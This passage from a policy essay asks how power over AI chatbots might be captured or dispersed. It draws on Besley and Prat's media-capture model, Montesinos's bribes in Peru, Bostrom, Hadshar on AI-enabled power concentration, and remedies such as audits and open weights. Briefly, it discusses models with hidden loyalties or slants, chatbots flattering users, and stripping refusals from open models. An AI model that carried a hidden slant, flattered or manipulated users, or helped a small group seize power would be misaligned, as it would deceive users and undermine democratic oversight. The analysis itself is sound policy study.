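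Hollywood is one of his best examples. In the early 1930s a handful of studios made most American films and also owned or controlled the most important cinemas. When Catholic campaigners threatened a boycott in 1934, the studios gave an office under Joseph Breen the power to approve every film, and kept films he had not approved out of their cinemas. A few executives agreed to this without any statute or official order, and for years almost every film Americans saw had gone through Breen's office. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against the studios in a case that forced them to give up their cinemas, and the system weakened over the next two decades.

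Several AI suppliers resemble those studios. Google makes Gemini and owns the leading search engine and the Android phone system. Elon Musk's businesses supply both Grok and the social network where it answers people. Radsch's proposal to separate models from the platforms that distribute them applies Wu's principle here. That separation would have stopped the studios' kind of control, but it can't separate the writer of a chatbot's answer from its distributor, because the chatbot finds the sources, selects which to use, writes the answer and delivers it in the same window.

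Wu also needs someone to enforce the separation, usually the same government he wants to keep at a distance. The danger is smaller than with an agency that judges answers, because a court can see who owns a company, and ownership changes slowly. But a president with the power to order a break-up could still offer to hold off in return for a company's cooperation.

### The case for a single authority

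Thomas Hobbes would have thought this division a mistake. In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after the English Civil War, he blamed the war on the belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared power, and wrote that "powers divided mutually destroy each other." He observed that when two people disagree about a sum, each thinks his own reasoning is right, and they will fight or never settle it unless they accept an arbitrator's verdict. He thought the same was true of disputes about right and wrong. Several arbitrators who disagreed would need another above them, so he concluded that somebody must make the final decision on everything. Because people act on their opinions, he argued, whoever keeps the peace must also decide which doctrines may be taught.

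This argument has some merit. In the eleven days before the vote, the agency might block a chatbot, a tribunal might restore it and a parliamentary committee might condemn both decisions, leaving voters unsure whom to believe. If AI fills public debate with more claims than anyone can check, the public will have a greater need for an accepted arbitrator.

But different disputes can have different final judges. A court can have the last word on whether to block a chatbot, parliament on what the law says, and voters on who sits in parliament. Countries have long lived peacefully with such arrangements. Hobbes also claimed that no doctrine that threatens peace can be true, which would let a sovereign call any awkward fact false. John Locke replied in effect that submitting to an absolute ruler for protection from your neighbours is like avoiding polecats and foxes but letting lions devour you.

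The modern argument for central authority is harder to answer, because it depends on technology rather than on how much people quarrel. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. If nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make at home from common materials, he argues, a few people among billions would have used them.

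His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns or solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives. Spreading control of such a technology is itself dangerous. If each of *n* independent holders has a probability *p* of misusing it in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1%, to take an illustrative figure, the chance would be 1% for a single holder and about 63% for a hundred.

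Bostrom considers extremely effective policing as a remedy, and describes a world where everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can stop a catastrophe. He doesn't recommend building this now, and he acknowledges that such powers could make a tyranny permanent. A single holder might also misuse the technology in ways that no one else could resist.

Persuasive AI on its own doesn't look like a black ball, which would have to cause what Bostrom calls devastation. He defines this as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. Most of the effect in the British experiments had faded within a year, and other persuaders can answer a chatbot. For censorship, having more independent suppliers lowers the risk rather than raising it, because an argument disappears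 from chatbots only if all the popular suppliers leave it out. If each of three suppliers had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that all three would is 0.1%. The chance would be higher if one official could call all three, because their decisions would no longer be independent.

A supplier can't easily give people a model's ability to persuade without its other abilities. A general-purpose model that argues well may also help someone break into computer networks or, perhaps, make a biological weapon. Anyone who releases such a model freely to stop a company or ministry from controlling what people hear also releases those other abilities. Bostrom's argument is therefore a reason not to give everyone the most capable models, but a much weaker reason not to give them to several institutions that can watch one another.

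### The best AI for every branch

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies how advanced AI could change society, proposed something close to that in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. Anyone who wants to launch a coup or run a company like Amazon today needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. Hadshar expects AI eventually to do most or all human work. A small group could then carry out enormous projects without anyone else's consent, and could pay for more workers by running more copies of a model. Journalists, judges and civil servants, who can now obstruct such a group, might lose their jobs to the same systems. She also doubts that checks and balances that developed over centuries at human speed will work at the speed of AI.

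Hadshar doesn't expect a dramatic end to democracy. In one of her scenarios, elections continue, but parties increasingly let biased AI systems run by large technology companies choose their candidates. Because nobody has a job, candidates compete to offer the most generous state payments. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else thinks about these matters. People may not notice that anything has changed. One objection is that almost everybody would lose from this and would act together to stop it. Hadshar replies that it could happen too fast, that wars or unemployment could distract people, and that those in charge could make many potential opponents rich.

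One remedy she favours is making sure that the legislature, the courts and investigative journalists have the most advanced AI, as well as the executive. Madison wrote that each branch's means of defence must be "commensurate to the danger of attack". A legislature's ambition will be of little use if the government has millions of AI workers and a parliamentary committee has a dozen clerks. In the invented case, a committee with a capable model could have put thousands of questions to the country's chatbots every week. It would soon have noticed that answers about pensions had shrunk to a short paragraph and a link to the ministry. Madison's rivals and Pettit's complainants can't act against a telephone call until someone notices its effects.

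Hadshar is very confident about what AI will be able to do, and her forecast may be wrong. She says that if AI stopped improving now, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. The proposal would still be reasonable in that case, because a committee that can audit chatbots is useful even if no government ever automates its civil service. But the proposal has a weakness that Madison's design lacked. If parliament, the courts and the newspapers all rent their AI from the company that serves the prime minister's office, a slant in that company's model affects all of them. To avoid this, they would need different suppliers, or models they could inspect and run themselves.

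She acknowledges that such remedies can easily shift power instead of reducing it. Auditors could make it harder for an AI company to seize power by checking its models for secret loyalty to its head. But the audits might also stop a well-meaning company from adding a way to disable its systems if the government turned them against the public. Government oversight of AI companies has the same drawback in reverse. Tools that help citizens organize will also help plotters. Asked whether governments or companies deserve more trust if people have to choose, she said there was no robust answer.

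Hadshar is wary of putting all AI development into one institution, even an international one. She and the philosopher Will MacAskill are more enthusiastic about a model based on Intelsat, which countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites together. An international body would govern the technology and contract the work out to several competing developers. This would keep the most dangerous capabilities under common rules without giving one developer all of them. But the body would still choose the developers, and a government with enough influence over that choice could favour those whose models suited it.

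## Whether competition among persuaders protects the public

Splitting control of AI among several suppliers protects people only if a government finds it hard to silence them all and their competition leaves the public better informed than a single supplier would. Economists have modelled both conditions, and receipts kept by Peru's intelligence chief help to test one of the models.

### What silence costs a government

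Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, modelled a government that pays news outlets to suppress a damaging story. They call its success media capture. (This is not the same as the capture of a protective power, since the outlets have no legal authority over anyone.)

In the model, the politician in office is either good or bad, and voters can't tell which before the election. If she is bad, there is some chance that every outlet gets proof of it. The story is worth *a* in sales and advertising, split equally among the outlets that publish it. She can offer each outlet money to keep quiet, and re-election is worth *r* to her. One report informs all the voters, so she gains nothing by silencing only some of the outlets.

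Suppose three outlets have a story that an incumbent wants to suppress, and *a*, the total revenue from publishing it, is 10. If all three publish, each earns about 3.3. But if two agree to keep quiet, the third can publish alone and earn the full 10, so the incumbent has to offer each outlet 10. Silencing all three therefore costs her 30, even though they would earn only 10 between them by publishing. Silencing four would cost 40. If re-election is worth 35 to her, she can afford to silence three outlets but not four.

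She may also have to spend more than 10 to give an outlet 10, because she risks prosecution or has to reward the owner through some wasteful policy. Besley and Prat use τ for the amount she must spend per unit the outlet receives. With *n* outlets, she buys the whole press if *n* < *r*/(τ*a*), and otherwise she buys none of it. In the example τ was 1, so the limit was 3.5. If the law makes secret favours twice as expensive, τ is 2, the limit falls to 1.75, and she can silence the press only if it has just one outlet.

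Besley and Prat expect τ to be lowest for state-owned media, unless something like the BBC's constitution protects their independence. It is also fairly low when an outlet's owner has other businesses that the government can help. Until 2003, the group that makes Fiat cars controlled two of Italy's three biggest national newspapers and stood to gain from limits on Asian car imports. Several AI suppliers are in a similar position because they sell computing services to governments.

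The number of outlets depends partly on the cost of starting one. Suppose each outlet has an even chance of getting the story, so the story's expected value to all of them together is 5. If running an outlet costs 1, five can cover their costs from their audiences, which is too many for the politician to bribe. If it costs 2, only two can, but a third will open because it can expect a bribe, and the politician can afford to bribe all three. A leading AI model costs an enormous amount to build, so on this reasoning the AI industry is easy to bribe.

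Figures from 88 countries fit the model. Where the state owned at least 30% of the market among the top five newspapers, heads of government had been in office for an average of 12.4 years, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. The gap between countries with concentrated and unconcentrated newspaper ownership was almost as large. Besley and Prat warn against treating these differences as effects of ownership, because leaders who stay in office longer also have more time to take over newspapers.

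### What Montesinos paid

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s. He bribed judges, politicians and the media, made many of them sign contracts or receipts, and filmed them taking the money. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to work out how much he paid between 1998 and 2000 to bribe each institution meant to check the government.

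| Whom he paid | Approximate monthly total | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | $250,000, partly a guess | Three of the five Supreme Court judges, and some in lower courts |
| Politicians | Less than $300,000 | Ten more votes in a Congress of 120 |
| Television channels | More than $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

The biggest channel received $1.5 million a month, five times as much as all the opposition politicians together. McMillan and Zoido's explanation for the difference is close to the model's. A congressman who asked for too much was easy to replace with another, and Montesinos bought two more defectors than he needed. But a single popular channel outside the deal could broadcast what all the others were hiding, so each owner could hold out for a high price. They also think Montesinos had more to fear from television, because it could tell millions of people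 about an abuse and let each of them know that the others had heard. Television owners were also richer than judges, which may explain part of the gap.

Montesinos paid Channel 2 $500,000 a month under a contract that let him review each day's news before it aired. The channel's previous owner, Baruch Ivcher, had been less cooperative and said he had turned down $19 million. In 1997, after the channel reported on torture by the intelligence service, the government took away Ivcher's Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own a channel, and a compliant judge gave control to the minority shareholders. The politician in Besley and Prat's model can only pay, but a real government can also punish. Punishing Ivcher had drawbacks for the government too, because it led to street protests and a case before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

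Montesinos didn't bribe all of the media. He said he didn't care about *El Comercio*, a respected newspaper that printed 80,000 copies, and he never bribed its small cable channel, Channel N. In the model this would have ruined the scheme at once, since one honest outlet informs everybody, but in Peru it made little difference for a long time. When Channel N alone broadcast an opposition press conference, Montesinos could still boast that the event "never existed".

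Then his bookkeeper took one of the tapes. On 14 September 2000, opposition congressmen played it to the press. It showed Montesinos paying a congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people who could not afford cable. The bribed channels then broadcast it too, although Montesinos had threatened their owners. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

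One independent channel therefore had the effect that is possible in the model, but other factors contributed substantially. McMillan and Zoido point out that the economy was weak, that many Peruvians thought Fujimori had just rigged an election, and that film of a man counting out banknotes is hard to deny. In the same year, the president of Ukraine stayed in office after the release of tapes on which he ordered officials to harass his opponents. A government caught on film today could also claim that the footage was AI-generated.

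### When another persuader leaves people less informed

In Besley and Prat's model, media outlets either publish the truth or keep quiet. Persuaders usually have subtler choices about what to investigate and which results to show. Economists study these choices in models of "Bayesian persuasion", in which a persuader decides in advance which test to run and must report the result truthfully. The audience knows how the test works and draws the correct conclusion from the result.

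Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, found that greater competition tends to increase the information people get when every persuader can run any test, including one that depends on the others' results. In a companion paper, they showed more generally that adding persuaders can't leave the audience less informed if each persuader, whatever the others disclose, can bring about any possible more informative outcome by himself. In equilibrium, no persuader wants to reveal more, because anyone who did would already have done so, but a newcomer might want to.

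An invented example shows how this can fail. A pension reform is as likely to hurt pensioners as not. The ministry has a test that gives the right answer three times out of four, and it must decide before seeing the result whether to publish it. If pensioners come to think that harm is unlikely, the ministry gains 1. If they are unsure, or think harm is likely but not certain, it gains nothing. If they are certain that the reform will hurt them, they bring down the minister, and the ministry loses 2.

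When the ministry is the only persuader, it publishes the test. Half the time the result is reassuring and the ministry gains 1, so it expects to gain 0.5, and pensioners learn something useful. Then a critic arrives with a laboratory record showing whether the test went wrong on this occasion. Pensioners can learn nothing about the reform from the record alone, but with both the record and the result they can learn the truth. The critic wants them to know the truth, so he publishes the record. If the ministry publishes the test as well, it has an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 2, an expected loss of 0.5. It therefore keeps the test secret, and pensioners know less than they did before the critic arrived, because all they have is a record of errors in a test they have never seen.

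The condition fails here because the ministry can no longer give pensioners a test they can mostly trust and has to choose between complete certainty and silence. If it could commission a new study unaffected by the critic's record, pensioners would again learn at least as much as before.

Most of the other evidence favours competition, within limits. In the model in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), sellers try to win a customer by revealing information about their own proposals. They reveal more as their number grows, and would reveal everything if it were infinite. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) compared one persuader with two in a laboratory. The two revealed more in total and their audience made better decisions, but they did not reveal everything, although the theory predicted that they would.

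### Why chatbots are not newspapers

In Besley and Prat's model, a government must pay a lot to silence an outlet because an outlet that publishes alone wins the whole audience. A chatbot supplier gains much less by keeping an awkward answer that its rivals have dropped. The person who asks about her pension doesn't know that the other chatbots now give a short paragraph and a link to the ministry, so she has no reason to switch. Suppose keeping the full answer is worth 1 to a supplier instead of 10. If silence is worth 35 to the government, it could then buy off 34 suppliers. In practice it would have to deal with only a handful, and in the invented case the director paid nothing and only made a telephone call.

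One honest chatbot does not inform everybody either, because a good answer in a private conversation reaches only one person. Channel N's viewers, by contrast, could tell their neighbours to turn on the television, and then everyone saw the same tape. The persuasion models also assume that the audience hears every persuader. If a companion chatbot tells a user that a candidate will cut his benefits, the candidate cannot reply, because she doesn't know about the claim.

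Rival suppliers may also make the same mistakes, because they train on much of the same text, some of it state-coordinated. Suzor and others on the Oversight Board tested models and found refusals to criticize repressive governments across suppliers. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor thinks carelessness, not deliberate censorship, could explain many of these refusals. Competition still helped in that test, since at least one model wrote everything the researchers asked for, but a user would have had to know which one.

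The chance that three suppliers would all leave out an argument is one in a thousand only if they do so independently. If a common source removes the argument from all of them one time in twenty, the chance rises to at least 5%, fifty times as high. Adding ten more suppliers trained on the same text would not bring it below 5%.

Competition may even reward manipulation. Besley and Prat mention two other models in which more outlets can mean more bias, one because readers like to have their beliefs confirmed and the other because reporters have their own ideologies. A user who enjoys flattery will probably choose the chatbot that flatters him most, and a supplier that refuses to compete on flattery will lose him. The persuasion models leave this possibility out because their audiences always know what the evidence is worth. Real audiences don't, and in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues,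 people could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

### A government that prefers a divided public

Cheap persuasion might also change which opinions a government wants people to hold. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for whatever policy it prefers, and doesn't know what it will prefer later. The elite can move public opinion, but each extra point costs more than the last. In this model, polarization means how close the public is to an even split, not how much the two sides dislike each other.

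Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of the public supports a policy the elite also wants this year. There is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite next year and have to bring support down to 50%. Suppose also that the cost of moving opinion is the square of the number of percentage points moved. If the elite waits, it has an even chance of having to move opinion by 30 points at a cost of 900, so its average cost is 450. If it moves opinion by 10 points now, at a cost of 100, it has an even chance of having to move it another 20 points later at a cost of 400, so its average total cost is 300. The elite therefore does better by undermining support for a policy that it favours and that already has a majority. In Kunievsky's model, a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and lower persuasion costs bring about the split faster.

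Competition between two opposed elites that take turns in power can either increase or reduce polarization. A divided public is easy for the current government to sway, but also for the next one. Each side therefore also has a reason to lock in its own view by pushing opinion so far in its direction that the other would find it impractical to reverse, which can make the public more united.

The model depends on opinions staying where the elite puts them, but in the British experiments most of the AI's effect faded within months. If opinions drift back like this, an elite gains little by preparing the public a year in advance and does better to persuade people just before it needs their support. Kunievsky also leaves open whether the elite is selfish or benevolent, and the same reasoning applies either way.

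### Filters that users choose

In 2020 a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed middleware, software from independent companies that ranks, labels or hides a platform's content according to each user's choice. One person might choose a filter from a newspaper and another a filter from a church. The group wanted to take decisions about political speech away from a few large companies without giving them to the government. Bluesky, a social network, already lets users choose among feeds and labelling services that outsiders run.

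Middleware for a chatbot could check an answer before the user sees it, flag a doubtful figure, or use a second model to find arguments the first one left out. This would reduce the supplier's power, because users would no longer see a slanted answer on its own. It would also make informal pressure harder, because an official who wanted the short paragraph on pensions to go unchallenged would have to persuade the filter companies, possibly dozens of them, as well as the supplier.

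Daphne Keller, a Stanford lawyer who liked the idea, soon replied with a list of unsolved problems in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2021. It wasn't clear whether small companies could process so much content fast enough, how they would earn money, or how they could afford moderators who understood every language and subject. There was also a privacy problem, because a filter that reads a user's feed also reads what that user's friends have posted privately. Chatbot conversations usually contain no friends' posts, but a filter would still read the user's own questions about debts and illnesses.

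Other critics feared that people would choose filters that shut out whatever they disagreed with. Fukuyama's group could fairly answer that people do this already, and that filters they chose themselves would at least not depend on one company's commercial interests. That seems right for adults who think about the choice, but most people keep the default, so whoever sets it would have much of the power the group wanted to disperse. A filter is also well placed to manipulate its user, who installed it because he trusts it. The danger from the state returns if a law requires filters to have a licence, because the licensing office could approve only filters that treat the ministry as a reliable source, without ever contacting a supplier.

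### Open-weight models

The supplier of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model answers. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy. The supplier can't slip a hidden instruction into that copy, and an official can't change it by calling the supplier. Publication also makes it much cheaper to offer a chatbot, which in Besley and Prat's terms means more outlets and a higher price for silencing them all.

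It therefore reduces both dangers, but only for people who use an independent copy. Most people will use a company's website or app, and that company can add its own instructions to an open model as easily as to a closed one. A slant from training also stays in every copy, as it did with DeepSeek's models, so many companies building on one such model would not provide independent views.

Open weights probably increase manipulation by campaigns and fraudsters, who can remove a model's refusals and retune it without anyone watching. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that a small open model can become about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Governments can also modify open models in secret, including governments that no supplier would accept as customers.

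### Publicly funded models

Because a public model has no profit motive, it reduces the risk that all the popular chatbots share the same commercial bias.

A chatbot funded by a ministry may increase the danger from the state more than any of the other designs. Besley and Prat expected state-owned media to be the cheapest to influence, and evidence from Peru supports this. Montesinos paid millions to private television, but the state channel doesn't appear among the bribes because he already controlled what it broadcast. A ministry can also threaten to stop funding the chatbot.

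Openness reduces this danger. The Swiss universities behind Apertus published its weights, training code and documented training data, so an outsider can look for signs of political interference and keep using an old version if a new one seems worse. A German-style board, with politicians in a minority, would also help. Neither protects much against a government that gives its own model every advantage, for example by building it into all school computers, until private models have hardly any users left.

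### Assistants that check other assistants

A person can't put every question to five chatbots, but software could. An assistant that works for the user might send the question about pensions to chatbots from several companies, compare the answers and report that two mention a loss the others leave out. This would address the problem of private conversations, because rival persuaders could reply without learning who asked.

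Some evidence suggests that people benefit from hearing AI systems argue with each other. Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had two models argue for different answers to a question about a text that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But unlike arguments about whether a reform is fair, these debates were about questions with right answers, and the judges could see which quotations from the text were genuine.

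A checking assistant reduces the power of any one supplier, and it would detect if an official had persuaded only some suppliers. It can't detect an argument that they all leave out. People also come to trust the assistant, so its maker gains much of the power that the suppliers lose. That maker is likely to be a leading supplier, because the assistant would come with the phone or the browser, and it would then be reviewing its own answers as well as its competitors'. A government would also find it easier to pressure the maker of one assistant that most people rely on than the makers of five chatbots.

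### Independent auditors

Auditors can examine what users cannot see, such as hidden instructions, tuning data and how answers differ between groups of users. They reduce manipulation by suppliers, and if they have the right to publish their findings, they can also expose a change made after a minister's phone call. Suzor asks for this kind of continuous outside assessment.

Who chooses and pays the auditors matters a great deal. In Gujarat, India, factories used to hire the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually higher. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed rate from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the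 factories then polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than slant, but an AI supplier that chooses its own auditor has the same power over it as the factories had over theirs.

The number of auditors also matters here, but only skilled auditors count. In one version of their model, Besley and Prat let outlets decide how much to spend on investigation, and found that a government bribes only the best ones, because the others never discover the difficult stories. Similarly, a country might license fifty firms to audit chatbots, of which only two can find a slant in a model's tuning. A supplier or minister who wanted to keep that slant out of the audit reports would need to win over only those two firms.

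Auditors can increase the danger from the state. If they copy users' conversations, they create another store of political opinions that officials may demand to see. If a public body appoints them, it can choose people who share its idea of a balanced answer, and suppliers will then adopt that idea to pass the audit. Choosing auditors at random, as in Gujarat, removes most of that discretion, but the public body can still influence who is on the list.
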